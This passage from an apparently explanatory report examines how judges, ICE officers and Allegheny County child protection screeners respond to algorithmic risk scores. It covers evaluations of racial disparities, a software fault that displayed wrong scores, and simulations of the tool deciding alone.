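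Judges' statements about their decisions are also ambiguous. According to a report that Albright cites, judges in New York City "routinely stated" that they released people only because the law forced them to. A judge who wanted to avoid blame would say this, but so would one who was obeying the law. Virginia judges gave more direct evidence of the motive when they described low scores as protection from blame in sex offence cases.

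A better test would vary public scrutiny while keeping the law and the tool the same. Elections come close to this, and the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied followed recommendations to detain much more often only in the run-up to a competitive election. Concern about reputation explains this pattern much more easily than respect for the law or trust in the tool, which would have to rise and fall with the election calendar.

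In the model, an election raises *M*, so the judge detains more people. The election study supports the part of Albright's explanation that says judges' decisions depend on the consequences they face for mistakes. It does not show the other part, that a recommendation reduces those consequences, because a judge might become stricter with high-risk defendants before an election even in a court with no risk tool.

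Albright also cites a finding by Angelova and colleagues that judges become harsher after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. The judges may be worried about public anger, which would be a change in *M*, or the news may have made violence seem more likely than it is, which would be a change in *p*.

The fading of the Kentucky reform's effect is hard to explain by either protection from blame or obedience to the law, because judges in 2016 had the same legal duty as before and could still point to the legislature if something went wrong. They may have learned that the recommendation protected them less than they had expected, but Albright's data end in June 2013 and cannot show this.

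Workplace influences may matter as well as each judge's private fear of blame. Dasha Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) studied judges who resisted a tool for predicting reoffending, and a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute emphasises organisational influences on that resistance.

One experiment could separate the main explanations. A court could give some judges recommendations that only they could see, and give other judges the same recommendations on the public record. A private recommendation could still inform a judge or appeal to a sense of duty, but it would not protect the judge from public criticism. If only the public recommendations changed decisions, the most likely reason would be that judges want to avoid blame.

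Albright referred to "reputational cover" in the 2024 abstracts, but in the more recent abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website writes only that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions". The newer wording seems about right for now, since that cost could include blame, a sense of duty or both.

### When immigration officials removed the release recommendation

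US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made the opposite change on 5 June 2017, when it stopped its risk assessment tool from recommending release. ICE officers use the tool to help them decide whether to detain or release people facing deportation. Before the change, the tool could recommend release, recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE also cut referrals by two-thirds, and the tool began to recommend detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

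*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025) compared cases from just before and just after that date. The share of people released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%.

Once the tool recommended detention for nearly everyone, officers overrode it only slightly more often than before. When they ordered a release against its advice, supervisors became more likely to overrule them. Officers and supervisors evidently did not adjust much to the recommendation becoming less informative about each person.

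Hausman reports that even before the change, ICE officers rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. The judge in the Dane County trial, by contrast, overrode advice to set cash bail far more often than advice to release.

The ICE study is weaker evidence than Albright's about recommendations alone, because ICE also changed the tool's flight-risk scores on the same day. Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scores from that of the missing recommendation. The reduction in referrals may have mattered too. The study does clearly show that the software change as a whole led to more detention.

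Obedience is a more plausible explanation at ICE than in Kentucky because ICE officers, unlike judges, answer to supervisors who can reverse their decisions. ICE's reason for the change was also openly political. The agency said it had removed the release recommendation to "better align" its processes with an executive order on immigration enforcement, according to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018). An officer who noticed the change would have had little doubt about what management wanted.

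Kentucky's legislators passed their recommendation as a public law, but ICE changed its policy by editing software, which is much harder for outsiders to notice. Someone who knew only that ICE used a "risk assessment" might have assumed that detention rose because the people being assessed were more dangerous, when in fact the agency had changed what its tool could recommend. Hausman argues that agencies should make such changes as openly as any other policy change.

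Blame and obedience are hard to separate inside an agency like this, because the people who give the orders also decide who gets criticised. According to HSToday, ICE released only 3% of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining in the 2022 and 2023 financial years. In a later review, government inspectors sampled 266 of these releases and found that officers and supervisors had failed to justify 190 of them properly. The sample did not include detentions that followed the tool's recommendation, so officers did not risk this criticism by detaining someone.

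## Allegheny County: what happened to investigations and removals after the tool arrived

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a child protection report with a very high risk score goes to an investigator unless a supervisor agrees to stop it. This default is stronger than those in Kentucky and Virginia, where judges can set aside a recommendation on their own authority. After the county introduced its tool in August 2016, investigations led to further action more often, and the gap between Black and white families narrowed in investigations and in removals of children from home. These results are more favourable than those from Kentucky or Virginia. However, the evidence on removals is less certain than that on investigations, and neither shows directly whether fewer children came to harm.

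### From a phone call to a score

Pennsylvania sorts reports of child maltreatment into two legal categories. Reports of abuse, including physical and sexual abuse, always lead to an investigation. The other category is mostly neglect, but it also includes problems such as truancy and drug use by parents. County staff decide whether to send these reports on for investigation ("screen in") or not ("screen out").

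Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS, 2024) reports that its screening staff makes more than 80 decisions a day. Before 2016, screeners could look up a family's history in the county's linked records but had no tool to help them weigh it. They screened in almost half of the lowest-risk reports and screened out one in four of the highest-risk ones.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool turns those records into a risk score. It estimates the chance that, if the county investigates, a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. Its inputs include earlier reports to child protection and records from courts and jails, but not race. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, but the county later dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The second version added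 birth records and stopped using records of public benefits such as food assistance, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

The tool gives every child in the household a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the result for the highest-scoring child. If three siblings score 7, 11 and 18, the household counts as an 18, even if the caller was worried about the child who scored 7.

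What appears on the screen depends on the score and the children's ages. These were the rules in 2024:

| Household | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 18 to 20, with a child under 16 | "High Risk Protocol", without the number | Investigate |
| Score of 1 to 12, with all children aged 7 or over | "Low Risk Protocol", without the number | Do not investigate |
| Any other | The score | None |

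The high-risk default is stronger than the low-risk one. A screener needs a supervisor's explicit approval to screen out a high-risk report, but not to screen in a low-risk one (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, 2026). The low-risk default also began later, in November 2018, and at first covered few reports.

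Investigators never see the score. They work in regional offices, away from the screeners, and decide for themselves whether the family needs services or the child is unsafe. If investigators knew a family had scored 19, they might search harder for problems and be quicker to seek a removal, which would help make the prediction come true. Because they don't know the score, the tool can affect removals only by changing which families they visit.

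### The independent evaluation of 2019

The county hired Stanford researchers through a competitive contract to evaluate the tool. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared about 31,000 children in neglect reports from before the tool with about 34,000 from December 2016 to May 2018. They left out the first four months of use, when the tool gave no score unless a child in the report already had a county record, so many newborns with troubled parents got no score.

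They counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action, such as services for the family, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. They counted a decision to screen out a report as accurate if nobody reported the child again within 60 days.

| Measure | All children | White children | Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate among those screened in | 42.9% to 46.6% | 39.3% to 46.4% | 47.3% to 47.5% |
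| Accurate among those screened out | 85.0% to 84.3% | 84.1% to 83.8% | 84.4% to 83.0% |
| Screened in | 48.2% to 46.2% | 43.7% to 42.9% | 53.1% to 50.3% |

*Each cell shows the rate before and after the county introduced the tool.*

The accuracy of investigations rose by 3.8 percentage points, or 2.9 after adjusting for changes in the kinds of families reported. That amounts to about 24 more children a month whose investigation led to further action, nearly all of them white. Decisions to screen out reports may have become slightly worse, mostly for children aged 4 to 6.

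The share of children screened in for investigation was lower after the tool arrived than before. But it had already been falling, and the decline largely stopped once the tool was in use. Without the tool, the county might have investigated even fewer families.

There were also signs that the tool's effect faded, as in Kentucky and Virginia. In an interrupted time series, the accuracy of investigations jumped by about 10 points, then fell back towards its earlier trend by about 0.3 points a month. At that rate, half of the gain would disappear in about a year and a half, but the monthly estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the gain lasted.

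Consistency was one of the county's main aims, and the bail simulations had suggested that most of the possible gain could come from treating similar cases alike. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no significant change in how much outcomes differed between screeners. But only 11 screeners had handled enough reports in both periods to be included, so the evaluation could easily have missed a real improvement.

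The county described the results more favourably than the evaluation did. Its *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released* (2019) listed lower racial disparities among the key findings, whereas the evaluation concluded that there were no large or consistent differences between racial groups. The accuracy figures are consistent with both descriptions. Before the tool, investigations of white children led to action less often than investigations of Black children. Afterwards the two rates were almost equal, because accuracy improved for white children and hardly changed for Black children.

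### Fewer investigations of Black families

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied race with more data, using 79,725 neglect reports from January 2010 to September 2019. They classed a report as Black if it involved at least one Black child, and as white if it involved a white child and no Black children. They used difference-in-differences to compare the two groups before and after the tool arrived. Because the tool applied to both groups, this comparison measures only whether it affected them differently, not its overall effect.

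Before the tool, Black families were 10.9 percentage points more likely than white families to be screened in for investigation. After the tool arrived, the gap shrank by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among families with the same risk score and similar allegations, it shrank from 6.4 points to 3.3, or by 48%.

The gap in investigation rates between Black and white families narrowed mainly because the county investigated fewer Black families. In the unadjusted estimates, the rate fell by about 4.0 points for Black families and about 0.7 points for white families. The drop for white families could be due to chance.

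Among high-risk reports, the tool generally increased investigations, and the racial gap fell by 6.0 points, from 9.2 to about 3.2. White families with high scores had been more likely to avoid investigation, so a default that applied to all high-scoring families affected them more.

The high-risk default also seems to have had the most lasting effect. The overall racial gap dropped sharply in the year the tool arrived and then partly returned, but the gap among high-risk reports stayed smaller. People may pay less attention to a score that comes without a default. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that they disregarded mid-range scores.

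Raw gaps do not show whether the county had good reason to investigate Black families more often, so Rittenhouse and colleagues also compared families whose children were equally likely to enter foster care within six months if left at home. Nobody can observe this for families that the county did investigate (the selective labels problem), so the researchers calculated a range. Black families were about 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to be screened in than equally risky white families before the tool, and about 6 to 7 points more likely after it. The remaining gap suggests that some unequal treatment continued.

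Rittenhouse and colleagues also found some evidence of greater consistency, since the racial gap varied less between the 29 screeners they compared after the tool arrived. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a screener needed only 20 reports in each period to be included. If ten of those reports involved Black families and ten involved white families, a gap of 20 percentage points could easily arise by chance.

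### Removals, with abuse reports as a comparison

Before the tool, a neglect report about a Black family was 3.7 percentage points more likely than one about a white family to be followed by a child's removal within three months. Afterwards the gap was 1.9 points smaller. But something other than the tool might have made the county more cautious about removing Black children, so Rittenhouse and colleagues used abuse reports as a comparison group, since the county investigates all of them with or without the tool.

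The comparison covers 2015 to 2019, because the county had deleted older abuse reports. The changes in removal rates below follow from the study's unadjusted estimates:

| | White families | Black families |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect reports | +0.5 points | −1.4 points |
| Abuse reports | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Difference | 0.0 points | −1.7 points |

Removals after neglect reports rose slightly for white families, but they rose just as much after abuse reports, so the tool probably wasn't the cause. For Black families, removals fell after neglect reports and rose slightly after abuse reports. After adjusting for the details of each report, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the racial gap in removals by 1.7 points, or 48%.

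This estimate has a standard error of 0.9 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 3.5 points to no change. The estimate without the comparison group is much more precise, but it can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes in how the county treated Black families.

It is also unclear how the tool would have reduced removals. The effect was concentrated among high-risk reports, where investigations generally became more common, and more investigations would normally lead to more removals. Rittenhouse and colleagues suggest that the extra visits may have brought families help that made removal unnecessary. Alternatively, investigators may have become less willing to remove Black children for reasons that were unrelated to the tool and did not affect abuse cases.

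The county has publicised larger effects than those in the published study. Allegheny County DHS's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* gives an 83% reduction in the screening gap for the highest-risk reports, compared with 65% in the published study. For removals, the figures are 73% and 48%. The county's larger figures come from a 2023 draft of the study.

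The figures for removals differ partly because the draft by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) counted removals only among families the county had investigated. For example, a county that receives 100 reports, investigates 50 and removes children from 5 families has a removal rate of 10% among those investigated. If it stops investigating 10 families that were never going to lose a child, the rate rises to 12.5%, although there are still 5 removals. If this happens more often for one race than the other, the gap between their removal rates changes even though every child's outcome is the same. The published study avoids this problem by counting removals among all reports, so its figures are better to use.

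### Fewer mistakes, if removal is the right test

In the 2023 draft, the researchers took no position on whether families were better off. In the published study, they argue that families were better off because two kinds of mistake became less common. A false negative is a report that staff screened out, after which a child entered foster care within six months. A false positive is a report that staff screened in, after which no child entered foster care within six months. The researchers also tried defining a false positive as an investigation that did not substantiate any allegation.

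| Share of neglect reports | White families | Black families |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 1.5% to 1.2% | 3.0% to 2.7% |
| False positives, by foster care | 37.0% to 35.6% | 42.8% to 41.2% |
| False positives, by substantiation | 21.7% to 17.8% | 24.8% to 20.2% |

Investigating fewer families would normally reduce false positives but increase false negatives. A fall in both suggests that screeners became better at choosing which families to investigate.

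That conclusion is better supported for white families than for Black families. If investigators became less willing to remove Black children, fewer of the Black children whom staff had screened out would later enter foster care, and false negatives would fall even if screening had not improved. Removals of white children did not fall, so this can't explain the improvement for them.

False negatives fell among high-risk reports, while false positives fell among the rest. More investigations of high-risk reports ended without a removal, though fewer ended without a substantiated allegation. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that these extra investigations are probably worthwhile, since a high-risk family may benefit from services even if the child stays at home. This is plausible, but they did not measure those benefits or the distress an investigation can cause.

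A larger difficulty is that every version of this argument relies on decisions by the child protection system itself. Removal is an imperfect measure of harm for several reasons:

- A child may suffer serious neglect that nobody reports again. The records then show a correct decision to screen out.
- An investigator may persuade a court to remove a child who was safe at home. The records then show a correct decision to screen in.
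- Two children in equal danger may have different outcomes because one has a grandmother nearby or a more cautious caseworker.

The same problem affects the score, because the tool was trained on past removals. If caseworkers removed Black children more readily than white children in equal danger, facts more common in Black families' records would predict removal without predicting greater danger, even if race were left out of the inputs. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which Black children were 55% more likely to enter foster care than white children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

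They acknowledge that removal decisions may be mistaken or biased, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often this happens, so a change in error rates over time is still informative. That is reasonable for a before-and-after comparison, especially as investigators don't see the score. But removals show only that a family with a score of 19 is more likely to have a child removed than one with a score of 12, not that it is more dangerous. An outcome from outside the child welfare system would help, such as the hospital stays for injuries that Grimon and Mills counted in a randomised trial in Colorado.

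The county does not consistently make this distinction. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". Elsewhere, the county describes it more accurately as a prediction of foster care placement. A screener who believes the score measures harm has more reason to follow it than one who knows it predicts what the agency and the courts will do.

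### Other reforms and the researchers' own stake

Rittenhouse and colleagues write that they know of no other changes to screening or investigation when the tool arrived. But the 2019 evaluation lists several. The county had required a home visit before screening out many families with a child under 7, and it lowered that age to 4. It began requiring visits to children schooled at home, and to families with at least four reports in two years but no investigation. It also gave screeners a larger role in recommending decisions to supervisors. For this reason, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince attribute their results to the tool "and associated policies".

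Comparing neglect with abuse reports does not remove the effect of these reforms, because the home visits were a way of deciding which neglect reports to investigate. The rule about repeated reports is the biggest problem. Families with four recent reports tend to have high scores, and if white families' reports had more often gone uninvestigated, the new visits would have affected those families most. The rule could then have produced some of the narrowing of the racial gap among high-risk reports.

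Rittenhouse and colleagues partly answer this kind of objection. A reform or trend unrelated to risk would have to affect Black and white families differently, and mostly at high scores, to produce the pattern they found. They also saw no consistent trend in the screening gap before 2016, and they adjusted for changes in the types of allegation and in who made the report. A general shift in attitudes to race is therefore an unlikely explanation. Their answer is less convincing against a rule aimed at families with long histories, but such a rule probably affected far fewer families than a default for every high score. In the 2019 evaluation, about a quarter of the children lived in households in the highest risk category.

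Two of the study's three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, also have a stake in the result. They disclose in the study that they helped build the tool under contract, still work with the county, and have interests in a data analytics company. Their stake is a reason to look for supporting evidence from people who did not build the tool.

In a second Stanford evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) compared the period before the tool with the period from October 2019, when a later version was in use. They found that the chance that a report was screened in rose by about 2 percentage points, mainly because of high-risk reports. Among screened-in children, removals within 180 days fell by 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 points after abuse reports. Racial differences generally narrowed but did not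 disappear.

These results agree, but they aren't conclusive, because the two periods were more than three years apart and the pandemic began partway through the second. The share of investigated families that the county accepted for services also fell by 8 percentage points, although the first evaluation had found that investigations led to action more often. Acceptance fell after abuse reports too, so at least part of the decline probably came from other policies.

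### A supervisor's approval, and the tool's use today

Kentucky's default was much easier to override, and judges there set aside about two-thirds of the recommendations for release. In Allegheny County, overriding the high-risk default requires a supervisor's approval, and supervisors overrode only about a quarter of these defaults in the early period. The approval rule plausibly explains the difference, but Kentucky also asked judges to release people who might then commit a crime, while Allegheny County asks screeners to investigate. A screener who fears blame for a child's death has a strong reason to agree. Nobody has tested whether Allegheny's default would work as well without the approval rule, or whether Kentucky's would have worked better with one.

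The county still uses the tool. Allegheny County DHS says staff consider the score alongside their own experience when they decide whether to open an investigation, refer the family to services or offer less intrusive help. In 2024 the department said supervisors "regularly" overrode both defaults.

Pittsburgh's public radio station, WESA (2023), carried a report that the US Justice Department was taking an interest in the tool. A local lawyer had complained to the department on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care.

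In its 2024 review, the department planned new training in how the tool works and considered showing screeners several scores for different outcomes. It also planned to study the tool's effect on child safety and to tell screeners when their overrides were likely to improve or worsen decisions.

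## Allegheny County: which errors screeners corrected, and what the tool would have done alone

For more than two years, a software fault made Allegheny County's tool show screeners some wrong scores. This gave researchers a rare chance to see whether screeners followed them. When the score was too low, screeners often sent the report on for investigation anyway. There is much less evidence on what they did when the score was too high.

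Other research estimates that if the tool had made the decisions alone, the gap between Black and white children in investigation rates would have been about twice as large. Screeners' overrides narrowed the gap, but that doesn't show the overrides were wise, and they made decisions less accurate when measured against the outcomes the tool predicts.

### A fault that hid parts of families' histories

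The tool calculates its score from county records while the screener handles the report. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros. Suppose a neighbour reports that two children are often home alone, and the family has had six earlier reports. If the query for earlier reports returns zero, the tool might show a 13 instead of an 18, but the screener can still open the county's records and find all six.

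After the county discovered the fault, the researchers compared the scores that staff had seen with scores recalculated from corrected inputs. The recalculated scores are also imperfect, because some facts, such as who the alleged perpetrator is, change as a case develops.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova's longer version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* covers 10,946 reports from August 2016 to December 2017 in which staff had a choice. The displayed score was exactly right in about 22% of them, too low in 53% and too high in 24%. Many of the errors were small, but they had a large effect on the high-risk default, under which staff need a supervisor's approval to screen a report out:

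| | Default appeared | Default did not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Should have appeared | 891 | 1,958 |
| Should not have appeared | 41 | 8,056 |

In this period, the default appeared for fewer than a third of the reports that should have triggered it. When it did appear, it was nearly always correct. We can therefore learn a lot from the fault about missing warnings but very little about false ones.

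### When the score was too low

Screeners did not simply follow the score, since they treated reports with the same displayed score differently. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others.

Investigators often agreed that these families needed help. They accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose scores in this range were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

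Staff probably did not realise that the scores were wrong. They only had to notice something worrying in the call or the file and give it more weight than the number on the screen. Several features of the job made this easier:

- Screeners spoke to the caller and gathered information about the family before they saw the score.
- They could look up the correct records in the county's own system.
- Many of them had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

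The tool also showed scores without reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that this could have helped or hurt. A screener who saw "earlier reports: 0" might have noticed the fault, but a busy one might have decided there was no need to open the file.

Among families with the same recalculated score, staff were more likely to investigate those whose displayed score had been too low than those whose displayed score had been right. The low scores themselves are very unlikely to have caused this. The more likely reason is that the fault did not affect families at random. A mistaken zero removes more from a long record than from a short one, and families with long records may worry screeners for reasons that even the recalculated score misses. The comparison still shows that staff did not follow the score blindly, but it can't show how well they would correct errors that affected families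 at random.

Fogliato and colleagues found that, among families whose recalculated score should have triggered the high-risk default, the share screened in rose from 65% before the tool was introduced to 77% afterwards. While the tool was in use, the share was about the same whether or not the default appeared. The supervisor's approval rule therefore can't fully explain the increase, since the default was missing for most of these families and the rule never applied to them.

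Most of the families with a missing default still had fairly high scores on the screen, and those scores may have been enough without the default. Staff may also have learned from using the tool to pay more attention to a family's history. Or the families who lost the default may have been more worrying than the others, in which case the default could have mattered more than the equal rates suggest.

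### When the score was too high

In the 2020 study, staff screened in 66% of the reports that displayed the high-risk default, but only 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. This suggests that staff recognised some of the false alarms.

The evidence is weak because the longer version contains only 41 false alarms. With so few, a figure of 57% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

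The longer version also compares how staff treated families with a mistaken default and similar families without one, and the results suggest some over-reliance on the tool. The odds of investigation were about 2.4 times as high for families with a mistaken default. Those investigations also seemed less likely to lead to services or to the reopening of an earlier case. Neither result meets the study's strict standard for statistical significance, but together they are a reason for caution.

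These findings can all be true if staff screen in a falsely flagged family less often than a correctly flagged one, but more often than they would without the flag. Staff would then be correcting part of the error and accepting the rest.

Other data suggest that staff corrected scores that were too low more than scores that were too high. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied 14,475 reports for which they had both the displayed score and the correct one. They compared reports with the same displayed score and similar details. Reports whose displayed score was too low were 12 percentage points more likely to be investigated than reports scored correctly, while those whose score was too high were only 4 points less likely.

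Screeners may find it easier to spot a worrying fact that the score doesn't reflect than to establish that a family is safer than its score suggests. They may also be more afraid of leaving a child in danger than of ordering an unnecessary visit. Either would make them better at correcting scores that are too low than scores that are too high.

### Did experience help?

Cheng and Chouldechova found some evidence that screeners who had worked without the tool relied on it less than other screeners did, but no evidence that they noticed more of its mistakes.

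The researchers divided 76 screeners into three groups. The 11 senior screeners had each handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and at least 300 afterwards. The 16 junior screeners had started after it arrived, and the other 49 were mostly temporary staff. All three groups handled reports with similar average risk scores.

Senior staff investigated more often than junior staff at almost every score, and their decisions followed the score slightly less closely. When the displayed score was 10 points higher on otherwise similar reports, senior staff were about 8 percentage points more likely to investigate, and junior staff about 11 points more likely.

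Experience alone does not easily explain this difference. Temporary staff followed the score about as loosely as senior staff, although most had much less practice. Supervisors also said they sometimes gave complex cases to senior staff, and a risk score may not reflect that complexity.

All three groups compensated for the fault about equally. When the displayed score was too low and no default applied, the chance of investigation was 14 to 15 percentage points higher in each group than for a correct score of the same size. This is encouraging for an agency with high staff turnover, because the junior screeners had never screened for the county without the tool. But they worked alongside people who had, and we don't know whether an office staffed entirely by newer screeners would do as well.

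The study does not measure whether anyone's decisions were right. Senior staff might have been investigating families who needed help, or investigating too many who did not.

Cheng and Chouldechova found that, while the fault lasted, staff were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate reports about Black children than reports about white children with the same displayed score. This gap almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for the direction of the errors, because displayed scores for white children were more often too high. After the county fixed the fault in February 2019, the gap at the same score was 5.5 points. Accounting for the allegations and other details of each report reduced it to 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

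That does not rule out bias. If people report Black families more readily, or describe the same behaviour in harsher terms, adjusting for the allegations hides some of the unequal treatment. The result also depends on which details a study adjusts for, since Rittenhouse and colleagues compared families with the same score and similar allegations and still found a gap of 3.3 points after the county introduced the tool.

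### If the tool had made the decisions

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares actual decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a simulated policy of investigating every child in a report that scored 15 or more, and nobody else. The simulation uses recalculated scores, so the fault does not distort it.

The simulated policy would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff screened in 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points. They investigated about 2,400 fewer Black children and 400 more white children than the policy would have. These totals count a child once for each report.

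The size of the gap depends partly on the cut-off. Of the cut-offs from 10 to 20, a score of 15 produces the second-largest gap. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 because the tool's screen labelled scores of 15 or more "high risk", and because it gives about as many investigations as actually took place. At every other cut-off the researchers tested, the tool alone would also have produced a larger gap than staff did.

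Fogliato and colleagues ran a similar simulation with the displayed scores, keeping the number of investigations the same as the real number. They counted reports instead of children and compared Black children with all others.

| Share screened in | Before the tool | Staff with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues: Black children | 52.5% | 61.8% | 71% |
| Cheng and colleagues: white children | 41.2% | 52.8% | 51% |
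| **Gap** | **11.3 points** | **9 points** | **20 points** |
| Fogliato and colleagues: Black children | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| Fogliato and colleagues: other children | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| **Gap** | **9 points** | **9 points** | **15 points** |

The researchers devised the simulated policy themselves, and an obvious objection is that nobody planned to let the tool decide. The county built the tool to assist screeners, and its leaders say they never use it to automate decisions.

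The comparison is still useful because it isolates what the overrides contribute. The county has to decide how easy to make them, and to do that sensibly it needs some idea of what would happen without them. Some critics also fear that a future government will automate screening to save money.

### Why the overrides narrowed the gap

One might assume that staff narrowed the gap by giving Black families the benefit of the doubt. The published totals suggest otherwise. The two middle rows of this table come from dividing the children in Cheng and colleagues' data according to what the simulated policy would have done:

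| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone would screen in | 71% | 51% |
| Share of these whom staff screened in | 69% | 65% |
| Share of the rest whom staff screened in | 45% | 40% |
| Staff screened in overall | 62% | 53% |

In both score groups, staff were slightly more likely to investigate Black children than white children. The overall gap narrowed because staff departed so often from the simulated policy for children of both races.

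If staff had ignored race and investigated 67% of the children with high scores and 42% of the rest, a high score would have raised the chance of investigation by 25 percentage points, instead of the 100 points if the tool had decided alone. High scores would still have been 20 points more common among Black children, so the racial gap in investigation rates would have been 0.20 × 0.25, or 5 points. The actual gap was 9 points, so the overrides reduced it by less than race-neutral overrides at the same overall rates would have.

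Some of the remaining difference may reflect differences in risk. Among children with high scores, 52% of Black children and 44% of white children scored high enough for the high-risk default, so the Black children in this group had higher scores on average. Fogliato and colleagues also found that staff responded similarly to changes in the score regardless of the child's race.

A smaller racial gap is an improvement only if staff had sound reasons for departing from the tool. Deciding each report by coin toss would remove the gap altogether, but it would not be good child protection.

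### What screeners said they were doing

To find out what those reasons were, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021. Staff said they weighed the whole report and treated the score as one more piece of information. They often thought the score gave too little weight to what the caller had just told them.

In one case the researchers observed, a friend reported a mother of four for alleged drug use and neglect. The score was 11, which the screener considered low. But some of the children were young, one had recently missed school, and there were urgent concerns about their teeth. The screener recommended an investigation because of these factors together, and said one or two alone would not have been enough.

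In another case, the score was 20. The family had many earlier reports and had used public mental health services more than 50 times. But the child was already in custody, so the screener saw no use in an investigation and wanted to screen the report out. The screener could hold this view and still accept the tool's prediction.

Nine of the 13 staff said that the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and too low if they had little. A family that pays for private therapy appears less in county records than one that uses a public clinic. Since Black families in the county have more contact with public services on average, correcting these errors could narrow the racial gap even if staff never thought about race.

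Seven staff members said they did not base decisions on a family's race, while five screeners said they kept race in mind because they believed people were too quick to report Black families. One supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome".

These interviews are good evidence of why staff override the tool, but weaker evidence of why the gap narrowed. They took place three years after the decisions in the data, when the county was using a newer version of the tool. The researchers had also shown staff figures on the racial gap before asking about it, which may have prompted staff to look for explanations. And staff screened out a slightly smaller share of high-scoring Black children than of high-scoring white children, when we might expect a larger share if corrections for contact with public services had strongly favoured Black families.

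### Did the overrides cost accuracy?

Judged by the outcomes that the tool predicts, screeners' decisions were less accurate than the tool's would have been alone. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision to screen out as accurate if neither happened. By this measure, 46.5% of actual decisions were accurate, compared with 51.0% under a simulated policy of following the tool alone.

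Staff were less accurate than the tool at every score from 1 to 9, because they investigated many children who were neither removed nor quickly reported again. They were more accurate at every score from 15 to 20. Among children whose scores should have triggered the high-risk default, 37.5% of the actual decisions were accurate, compared with the 32.1% that would have been accurate if the county had investigated them all.

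The second result sounds like evidence of skill, but it probably isn't. Even in this group, about two-thirds of the children had neither outcome, so screening out almost any of them was more likely than not to count as accurate. Staff screened out 21% of the group. If they had chosen that 21% at random, about 40% of the decisions would have been accurate, slightly more than the real figure:

0.79 × 32.1% + 0.21 × 67.9% ≈ 39.6%.

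A high accuracy figure does not necessarily mean good decisions. Most children have neither outcome, so a county that investigated nobody would be accurate almost 80% of the time, if the outcomes stayed the same. The comparison between staff and the simulated policy, which favours the tool, is fairer than this suggests because both involve investigating a similar number of children.

However, the outcomes also depend on the screeners' decisions. A child is less likely to enter foster care if nobody investigates, and may be more likely to be reported again. This selective labels problem could make the tool look better or worse than it is.

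Staff also said they were trying to predict something different from what the tool predicted. They asked whether there was food in the fridge, whether a parent was using drugs and whether a child was often alone. Several thought foster care placement within two years had little to do with whether a child was safe now. The overrides lowered accuracy in predicting removals and new reports by about 4.5 percentage points, but nobody has measured whether they made children less safe.

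### How the gap can shrink in both comparisons

In the research described in the previous section, the racial gap narrowed after screeners began using the tool. The tool alone would have produced a wider gap than screeners did before they had it. Both findings can be true because the first is about screeners' decisions with the tool, and the second is about what the tool would have decided without them.

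An invented example shows how the gap can be smallest when people and the tool work together. A county receives reports about 100 Black families and 100 white families. Sixty of the Black families and 40 of the white families have high scores.

- Before the tool, screeners investigate 60% of high-scoring and 50% of low-scoring Black families, but only 50% and 40% of the equivalent white families.
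- With the tool, they investigate 70% of high-scoring and 35% of low-scoring families of both races.
- The tool alone would investigate every high-scoring family and no others.

| | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 56 | 44 | 12 |
| Screeners with the tool | 56 | 49 | 7 |
| Tool alone | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The racial gap before the tool had two causes: screeners treated families with the same score differently, and more Black families had high scores. The tool removes the first cause by making treatment more consistent. If screeners always followed the tool, though, the difference in scores would have its full effect on the gap. Frequent overrides limit that effect.

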